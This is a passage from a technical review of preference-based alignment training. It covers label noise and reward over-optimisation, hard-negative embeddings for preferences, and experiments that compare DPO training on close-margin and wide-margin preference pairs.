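Label noise does more damage when a policy optimises against the scores than when a developer only uses them for ranking. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of them and equally large. Out of 500 responses, the one with the highest true reward would be about 3.0 above average. The one with the highest score would be only 2.1 above average in true reward, despite a score of 4.3, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score.

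Errors of this kind only make optimisation less effective. Over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses starts to fall, requires errors that grow for unusual or extreme responses. A reward model that estimates long-range differences poorly is likely to make such errors.

In an early study, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) linked over-optimisation to noisy labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with labels from crowdworkers, from a noisy simulation of crowdworkers, or from GPT-4 with a single prompt. The simulation used 13 language-model annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels. With human and noisy simulated labels, more optimisation first raised the win rate and then lowered it, but the win rate did not decline with the consistent GPT-4 labels.

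GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as one person did (65 and 66 per cent), so they differed mainly in consistency. On a measure of how much annotations varied, humans scored 0.35, the noisy simulation 0.43 and GPT-4 0.1. Over-optimisation was strongest when the simulation included both the varied annotators and the random reversals, but it also seemed to occur with the reversals alone. However, in the GPT-4 condition, GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the data and to judge the win rates, so any bias it had would have affected both.

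Dubois and colleagues partly addressed this by having people judge some of the trained policies:

| Source of the training labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulation | 43% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Consistent labels were much better than the simulation's noisy ones. But the crowdworkers' labels produced the best policy even though they varied more than GPT-4's, so consistency can't make up for labels that reflect somewhat different preferences.

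Later experiments support part of this account. Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent and found that best-of-500 selection gained less as errors increased. They also tested a simpler classifier that learns whether each response won its comparison but ignores the pairing. Bradley-Terry reward models did better than this classifier when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, but lost more as errors increased. Selection was always from 500 responses, so the experiment couldn't show whether quality eventually declines with more optimisation. In the 2026 scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, more comparisons still brought steady gains with a third of the labels wrong. Noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model therefore seems manageable with enough varied data. Over-optimisation is a greater risk with a set of close pairs, which has more noise and less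 information about long-range differences.

### Hard negatives for an embedding of preferences

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) is a useful test case because it describes learning about preferences by training an embedding. Online deliberation platforms let people write opinions and vote on one another's statements. Blair and colleagues wanted an encoder that places a person's own text near statements the person would endorse. Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to wording. One gave a similarity of 0.87 to two statements that differed by a few words but took opposite sides on whether something should be legal. It gave only 0.82 to the first statement and another that agreed with it in different words.

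GPT-4o rewrote each anchor opinion twice, once as a positive that expresses the same opinion in different words and once as a negative that reverses the opinion but keeps most of the wording. The encoder was then trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on differences in cosine similarity. Using InfoNCE instead made no practical difference to accuracy on real votes (68.6 per cent, compared with 68.7 for Bradley-Terry).

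To measure the effect of hardness, they also had GPT-4o write an easy positive, almost a copy of the anchor, and an easy negative, which disagrees in different words. The table shows how often the encoder ranked the two candidates correctly, on new hard triplets and on real participants' votes:

| Training triplets | Hard triplets | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| Easy positive, easy negative | 71.1% | 64.3% |
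| Hard positive, easy negative | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| Easy positive, hard negative | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Hard positive, hard negative | 79.9% | 68.5% |

Hard negatives help here too, and they account for most of the gain on the hard test triplets. But GPT-4o wrote those triplets with the same instructions as the training ones, so the real votes are a better test. The gain on the real votes is smaller, and getting all of it requires both a hard positive and a hard negative.

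These negatives are hard only for the encoder. The two statements in a pair have similar wording, but anyone can see that they take opposite sides on a law, so the gap in preference is wide. GPT-4o's instructions determined the labels, so no annotator had to choose between nearly equal options. Like the two stain-removal answers that differ only in recommending cold or hot water, these pairs provide no evidence for using pairs with a small quality gap.

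Accuracy still depended on correct labels. When Blair and colleagues swapped the positive and negative in 10 per cent of the training triplets, accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0 to 77.1 per cent, and with 30 per cent swapped it fell to 64.1 per cent. Accuracy on real votes fell less, from 68.6 to 67.8 per cent with 30 per cent swapped.

The target also allows for similarity in both opinion and wording. Blair and colleagues split the difference in cosine similarity between the two candidates into a part due to opinion and a part due to everything else, such as wording. In hard triplets, the wording favours the wrong candidate, and they prove that reducing the weight on wording from its normal value to any level down to zero then lowers the average loss. But they stopped training after 46 steps, because continuing would have given wording a negative weight and pushed statements apart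 for being phrased alike. They did not aim for the greatest possible separation, even though the labels were certain and the embedding had many dimensions.

### The embedding inside a reward model

One could object that a reward model also contains an embedding. Its last layer usually computes

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and w is a single list of weights. The network has plenty of room to represent the difference between hot and cold water before it reduces everything to one number. If training can change φ, a hard pair with a reliable label may teach it to notice such details, much as a fox teaches an encoder to notice muzzles.

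The objection is right about what the network can represent, but the loss depends on the two vectors only through w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻). At any step, the gradient from every pair moves the chosen response's vector in the direction of w and the rejected response's vector in the opposite direction. In a contrastive encoder that scores by dot product, the gradient moves each positive towards its own anchor and each negative away from it, and the anchors point in many directions. Contrastive training can therefore spread examples across the whole space, while reward training directly separates two responses only along w.

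Replacing the single number with a vector removes this restriction. Blair and colleagues did this by leaving the encoder unchanged and learning a projection L from votes on each topic. They score statement x for a person who wrote text a as

−|L(a) − L(x)|²

so people with different views can have different rankings. With 20 dimensions, this predicted 77.6 per cent of real votes correctly, compared with 68.6 per cent for the encoder trained on hard triplets. About 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to match that encoder, which suggests that the original embedding already contained much of the relevant information. Accuracy was lowest with one dimension and stopped improving at about 20.

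When people rank answers differently, a close vote can also come from strong preferences on both sides. Suppose 61 per cent of people prefer a one-line answer about the stain, the rest prefer a detailed list, and each person picks the answer they prefer 95 per cent of the time. The overall vote is about 60 to 40, so a single reward should give the short answer an advantage of 0.41. A model that is given each person's group should instead use a gap of 2.94 in favour of the answer that group prefers. Wide separation is correct here, but it requires information about the person that ordinary preference data doesn't include.

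Other models use vectors to represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Blair and colleagues mention one by Yifan Zhang and others that gives each response a vector v and scores a comparison with a skew-symmetric matrix, for which swapping the responses reverses the sign. In two dimensions, the score for response 1 over response 2 can be

s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

where (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are their vectors. If every b is 1, this is a₁ − a₂, the ordinary difference between two rewards. But three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next with a score of 0.87, or 70 per cent of the time. The best a scalar reward can do is to give all three the same score and predict even votes.

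The slight excess of cyclic votes in Chatbot Arena suggests that such models would only slightly improve predictions there. They also make the policy's goal less clear, because no response in a cycle is best and a developer has to decide which opponents the policy should beat. Using vectors doesn't change the target for a close pair. If 60 per cent of people prefer one response and the model knows nothing else about them, the score for that comparison should still be 0.41.

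## Experiments that trained on hard and easy preference pairs

Several research groups have compared training policies on hard preference pairs with training them on easy or random ones, and their findings conflict. In some experiments, training on hard pairs worked better than training on random pairs, but in others the policy wrote better answers when the hard pairs were removed. Some of these findings only appear to conflict, because researchers have used "hard" to mean at least three different things.

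### Similar texts, close ratings and unsure policies

A pair may be hard because its two texts are alike, as with the answers about the wine stain that differ only in recommending cold or hot water. Researchers measure this similarity by counting the edits that turn one text into the other, or by comparing the texts' embeddings.

More often, a hard pair is one with a small rated margin, meaning a person or model gave the two responses nearly the same score. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than one point apart. The rated margin comes closest to measuring the quality gap, although it also reflects the rater's mistakes.

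Hardness can also depend on the policy's predicted margin. Before a pair has a label, only the size of this margin is known, and a hard pair is one where it is near zero. Once the pair has a label, the policy can be wrong as well as unsure, and the pairs with the highest loss are the ones it gets badly wrong:

| Predicted margin for the chosen response | Loss | Hard before labelling? | Hard after labelling? |
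|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | No | No |
| 0 | 0.69 | Yes | Moderately |
| −2 | 2.13 | No | Yes |

A researcher who looks for margins near zero and one who looks for high losses will therefore pick mostly different pairs.

### Experiments in which hard pairs helped

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, chose pairs by predicted margin before labelling them. They first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they selected one of the 28 possible pairs, either the one with the smallest predicted margin, the one with the largest, or the first two responses. They used PairRM in place of human annotators to label the selected pairs, then trained the policy on them with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the smallest margins gave the best results and the largest margins the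 worst, regardless of the number of prompts.

They also ranked all 20,000 pairs in the dataset by margin. Training on the 15,000 with the smallest margins worked better than training on the full set, while training on the 15,000 with the largest margins worked worse. Over several rounds of sampling and training, a policy that always trained on the smallest-margin pairs kept improving, whereas one that trained on random pairs gained little from further rounds.

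The comparison is well controlled, because the labeller, the training method and the number of pairs stayed the same. But PairRM was also the main judge of the trained policies, so its label on a near-tie was correct by definition. (GPT-4 judged them too, to check that the policy had not just learned PairRM's quirks.) The smallest-margin pairs also weren't necessarily close in quality. The policy's implied ranking agreed with PairRM on 55 per cent of them and on 63 per cent of the largest-margin pairs. A policy that ranks so poorly can have a margin near zero on two responses of very different quality. The experiment therefore supports training on what the policy hasn't yet learned, but it doesn't show that training on near-equal answers helps.

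Zou and colleagues used the rated margin. Their method, HPS, trains the best response to a prompt against the responses ranked below it, weighting each by the exponential of its reward so that the highest-rated rejected responses count most. To save computing time, it draws one rejected response per training step from this weighted distribution. On HH-RLHF, the average reward margin was 89 per cent higher than with DPO and other methods, and 83 per cent higher when they tested the same policies on a separate safety dataset.

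The reward scores were only comparable to those of the other methods. The margin, which the loss was designed to widen, is the gap between the preferred response and its closest competitor. Zou and colleagues take a wider margin as a sign of fewer harmful outputs, but DPO-style training can widen a margin while making both responses less likely. Zou and colleagues also prove that HPS needs less data than the Plackett-Luce loss, but this may be because HPS doesn't rank the rejected responses against one another, as the Plackett-Luce loss does.

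Like MC-PO, HPS picks among responses that someone has already ranked, so it needs no new judgments on close pairs.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, used almost-correct solutions to maths problems as the rejected solutions in preference pairs. In one example, someone buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10 per cent discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution gives the correct discounted price, $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20. An automatic verifier found such errors by comparing the steps with a reference solution, looking for contradictions between steps and checking the algebra. It combined six measurements into a wrongness score, and rejected solutions had to score between 0.3 and 0.7. By the published weights, the notebook solution scores 0.37. This selection reduced about 600,000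 solutions to some 10,000 preference pairs.

Three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained with DPO on either these pairs or random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark:

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
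| General assistant | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned on maths solutions | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Maths specialist | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

Hard pairs beat random ones by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every row. The number of training steps was the same, but the hard-pair runs also gave more weight to solutions that were more wrong or less predictable. The hard pairs probably had better labels too. In a random pair, the chosen response could be a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and Lu and colleagues blame such pairs for the drop on MATH. So the gain can't all be credited to hardness. Still, the hard pairs closely resemble hard negatives in contrastive learning, since the two texts are similar and one is definitely wrong.

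### Experiments in which hard pairs hurt

The best-known evidence against hard pairs comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They measured difficulty by validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair the policy had not trained on. To score every pair, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half, then repeated this with two more random splits. Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Four models, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned to rank 300 test pairs in much the same order.

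They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k. All four performed better when trained on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of pairs than on the full data. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. Because the training recipe was the same, this is good evidence that the hard pairs hurt performance under that recipe.

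The final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The advertised gain of 9 to 16 points over DPO refers to the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which favours long answers. The length-adjusted gains were 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B. The DPO scores in this comparison came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may also have contributed. When *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* repeated the comparison with publicly released DPO models, its own Selective DPO runs and GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-adjusted gain disappeared:

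| Model and experiment | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw | DPO, length-adjusted | Selective DPO, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Gao and colleagues | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B, repeat | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Gao and colleagues | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, repeat | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

When researchers proposing a rival method repeated the experiment, Selective DPO's lead on Arena-Hard shrank from 7–8 points to 0.2 or less. They may not have tuned Selective DPO as carefully as its inventors did. But the inventors, Gao and colleagues, acknowledge that it tends to produce longer responses, so length probably accounts for part of the original gain.

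They argue that the hard pairs were too difficult for the model, and that most were not mislabelled. To test this, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of Argilla-7k, and performance still dropped. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but little else. Suppose 20 per cent of all labels are wrong and the models used for scoring rank every pair correctly. The wrong labels then have the highest losses and all fall within the hardest 40 per cent, along with an equal number of correct ones. Reversing every label in this group corrects half of them and spoils the other half, so 20 per cent of the dataset is still wrong, whereas removing the group would eliminate every error.

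In another, more convincing test, they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM, a separate reward model, disagreed with. This raised the raw win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. If ArmoRM was usually right, plainly wrong labels were not the main problem. Near-ties could still have been the problem, because reversing the label on a near-tie replaces one unreliable label with another.

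*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found a similar pattern with rated margins. It divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Both AlpacaEval win rates fell as the margins shrank. The paper also describes a 2025 method by Deng and colleagues that keeps wide-margin pairs and discards close ones. But it cites another experiment where removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of truthfulness, so the benefit of removing them may depend on the task.

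In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model on 30 per cent of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label the rest. Policies trained on the pairs whose two responses it scored furthest apart did better than policies trained on all of its labels. On HH-RLHF and its harmlessness subset, performance rose steadily as they kept fewer and more confidently labelled pairs. The labeller was the same throughout, so the improvement probably came from the selection of pairs.

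The claim that these labels beat human ones is less secure. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained policy's response above one from the same policy before preference training. That earlier policy had been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, which depended on who labelled the data, so the policies trained on human labels were compared with a different baseline. The small labeller's choices also matched human ones on only about 63 to 69 per cent of pairs. Its labels may have done better because they were more consistent than human ones, or because their errors resembled those of the reward model that judged the results.

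Their final method keeps close pairs but gives them less weight, multiplying each pair's loss by 2σ(d) − 1, where d is the difference between the small model's scores. The weight is 0.10 at a difference of 0.2, 0.46 at 1 and 0.91 at 3. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, this scored 72.3 per cent, compared with 68.5 for keeping only the most confident 30 per cent of pairs, so the less confident pairs seem to have had some value. In tests with Qwen models, the same formula scored 72.7 per cent and a weight of σ(d), which never falls below one half, scored 69.4, which suggests that close pairs should count for less than σ(d) allows. But a third formula did worst, at 68.4, although it also gives ties no weight and differs in treating all differences above 1 alike, and every figure comes from a single run.

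Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, trained directly on human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. Their method removes pairs that the starting policy ranks in the wrong order if training makes the predicted margin even worse. It then thins out pairs with small margins, arranges each batch to contain a wide range of margins, and adds a term to the loss that encourages larger ones. Across several models, the length-adjusted win rate rose by an average of 3.4 points. The effect of close pairs is hard to extract from this bundle, and the printed formula for thinning them out appears to do the reverse. It keeps a pair whose margin has size x with probability

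½ [1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)]

With τ at 1 and γ at 0.5, this keeps 98 per cent of pairs with a margin of 0 and 2 per cent of those with a margin of 2. The formula may be a misprint, but as it stands the experiment provides no clear evidence about close pairs.

### Separating the gap from the quality of the answers

When a pair has a wide rating margin, the chosen response is usually better, and the rejected one worse, than in a pair with a narrow margin. A policy might learn more from wide-margin pairs just because their chosen responses are better.

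Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, make it possible to separate the two. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the policy, scored them with ArmoRM and calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. For each of four starting models, they trained one policy with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, making 84 policies in total.

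The table keeps the chosen response at μ + 2σ and varies the rejected one. It gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rejected response | Gap | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + σ | 1σ | 15.9% | 34.6% | 11.2% | 21.9% |
| μ | 2σ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| μ − σ | 3σ | 18.9% | 47.7% | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| μ − 2σ | 4σ | 19.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
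| Worst of 200 | More than 4σ | 14.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 30.9% |

For all four models, training on the closest pairs worked less well than training on pairs with a gap of two to four standard deviations. The widest gaps weren't best either. Pairing the best of 200 responses with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, but not the best policy. The worst response may be so bad that the policy can tell it apart without learning anything useful. They recommend using the response at μ − 2σ as the rejected one, but for Llama 3 Instruct any rejected response from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well.

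The quality of the chosen response matters separately from the gap. Llama 3 Instruct scored 38.8, 43.7 and 47.8 per cent when trained on the three pairings with a gap of two standard deviations, with the score rising as the quality of both responses rose. Raising both responses therefore added 9 points, while widening the gap from two to four standard deviations added less than half a point. The two base models also did best with the highest-quality of these pairings, though Mistral Instruct did best with the middle one. A comparison of wide and narrow pairs that doesn't control for the quality of the chosen response, such as the one with three groups of UltraFeedback pairs, may therefore exaggerate the effect of the gap.

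Good answers alone are not enough, however. Llama 3 Instruct scored only 25.9 per cent when trained on pairs of the best response and the one at μ + 2σ. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 200 responses lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so the two responses in each pair are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, separate the rated margin from textual similarity. They score each pair by

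(σ(r) − ½) / (e + p + 1)

σ is again the S-shaped curve, r is the rated margin, e is the number of token edits between the responses, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high only if its responses differ clearly in quality and little in other ways. Two long answers about the wine stain might differ in tone, layout and use of emojis as well as in whether they recommend hot water, and the preference label DPO trains on doesn't identify which difference led to the preference.

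Across many training sets, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in length-adjusted win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the rated margin alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. So policies improved more when the texts were similar and their ratings were far apart. The training sets also differed in which models wrote the responses, which may account for some of the correlation. But selecting high-scoring pairs from an existing pool of responses also improved results.

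Choosing similar texts can be consistent with the Fisher information calculation, even though the calculation favours responses with different content. The calculation assumes that the model will be trained on enough comparisons to estimate the value of each feature. With few labels, or when one style nearly always wins, an irrelevant difference can look like the reason for the preference.

### Which explanation fits

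All of these experiments trained a policy with DPO or a similar loss, so none of them tests whether hard pairs help a separate reward model. They differ in how they measured hardness and who supplied the labels:

| Study | Measure of hardness | Labels | Result for hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Predicted margin near zero | Reward model | Better than random |
| Zou and colleagues | Small rated margin | Human dataset, with reward scores | Wider margins, similar rewards |
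| Lu and colleagues | Nearly correct solution | Answer checks and verifier | Better than random |
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | Mostly language models | Worse |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Small rated margin | Language model | Worse with DPO |
| Afzali and colleagues | Small rated margin | Small model trained on human labels | Worse |
| Ru and colleagues | Small or falling predicted margin | People | Unclear |
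| Xiao and colleagues | Small rated margin | Reward model | Worse |
| Huang and Goyal | Similar text; small rated margin | Reward model | Better if similar, worse if rated close |

Differences in how the studies measured hardness explain much of the conflict between their results. In every study that clearly tested pairs with small rated margins using ordinary DPO, those pairs gave worse results. Hard pairs helped when the policy was uncertain about them, or when the two texts were similar but clearly different in quality. Even the two studies that used the policy's own margin are compatible. Yang and colleagues favoured pairs with margins near zero. The policy confidently misranked many of the large-margin pairs they avoided, disagreeing with PairRM on 37 per cent of them. Gao and colleagues would have classed those misranked pairs as hard and discarded them.

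Label noise probably explains some of the remaining damage. The clearest evidence is a comparison by Huang and Goyal that changed only the labels. For each prompt, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In one version ArmoRM picked the better response, and in the other the Gemma response always counted as better, which reversed roughly 30 per cent of the labels. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2 per cent. It rose to 20.0 per cent with ArmoRM's labels but fell to 10.3 per cent with the always-Gemma labels. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 (14.1 and 13.3 per cent), and on Arena-Hard the Llama 3.2 model did slightly better with the always-Gemma labels. The label errors always favoured one model's style, so they may do more harm than random flips on close pairs would.

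ArmoRM gives the same response the same score every time, so random noise in the labels can't explain the results of Xiao and colleagues. When they trained the policy to prefer the best response over the one at μ + 2σ, its training loss hardly fell. A consistent label can still be unpredictable for the policy if it depends on quirks of the reward model, which is likely for the highest of 200 scores. Exact labels therefore help only if the two responses differ in a way that the policy can learn, such as when one contains an arithmetic mistake.

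Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to limited model capacity, arguing that small models can't learn subtle distinctions. When they trained Qwen models on Argilla-7k from the easiest pairs to the hardest, the best share of the data to use rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the hard labels were pure noise, a larger model should benefit no more from them than a smaller one. But using more of the data also means training for longer, and larger models may simply tolerate more training. The shares are also rather imprecise because they come from the peaks of fitted curves for three model sizes.

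Other results give the capacity explanation mixed support. Afzali and colleagues found that the advantage of their weighted labels over human ones on HH-RLHF shrank from 9.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy to 1.8 for one with 14 billion. With the older OPT models, however, the advantage was largest at 6.7 billion parameters and slightly negative at 1.3 billion. The maths experiments also show that 1.5-billion-parameter models can learn from subtle errors. Capacity may limit which differences a policy can learn, but a small rated margin does not reliably indicate where that limit is.

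The choice of loss matters too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* first used ordinary DPO on the easier pairs in UltraFeedback, then compared three ways of treating the 7,387 closest pairs: continuing with DPO, discarding them, or fine-tuning on their chosen responses alone. Fine-tuning gave the best length-adjusted win rate. With Llama-3-8B, the full method, MixDPO, reached 14.4 per cent on this measure, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO, but its win rate on Arena-Hard was lower (16.6 per cent against 20.4).

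The paper presents this as evidence that close pairs contain useful information that DPO fails to extract, partly because of likelihood displacement. But supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected response, so the comparison contributes little beyond the choice of which response to imitate. If both responses are good, even a flipped label does little harm. Fine-tuning on the same number of chosen responses from wider pairs would show whether closeness contributed to the gain. The gain also largely disappeared when the researchers raised the threshold so that about half the dataset went to fine-tuning. The length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8 per cent, about where the model had started.

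### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate noise from the other explanations by collecting many human votes on the same close pairs, then training one policy on a single random vote per pair and another on the majority vote. At a quality gap of 0.5, a single vote is wrong 38 per cent of the time, while a majority of about 42 votes is right 95 per cent of the time. Labelling 2,000 pairs this way would take about 84,000 votes, or 2,800 hours at two minutes per vote. Researchers would need one set of votes to find the close pairs and another to label them, because some pairs look close only by chance.

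A third policy would train on the same number of wide pairs with 38 per cent of their labels reversed at random, and a fourth on wide pairs with correct labels. The chosen responses in all four sets should be similar in quality and length, since both affect the win rates. New annotators would then compare the policies' answers.

If noise is the main cause, majority labels should remove most of the performance gap between the close pairs and the correctly labelled wide pairs, and training on the wide pairs with reversed labels should give results about as bad as training on the close pairs with single votes. If the close pairs still give bad results with majority labels, repeating the experiment with a larger policy would test whether limited capacity is the cause. Training a reward model on the same four sets, and then optimising a policy against it, would show how much of the problem is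 specific to DPO.

The researchers should also record the policy's predicted margin on every pair before training. Comparing confident and uncertain predictions among pairs with the same quality gap would then show whether the advantage that Yang and colleagues found under PairRM's labels also holds under human labels.
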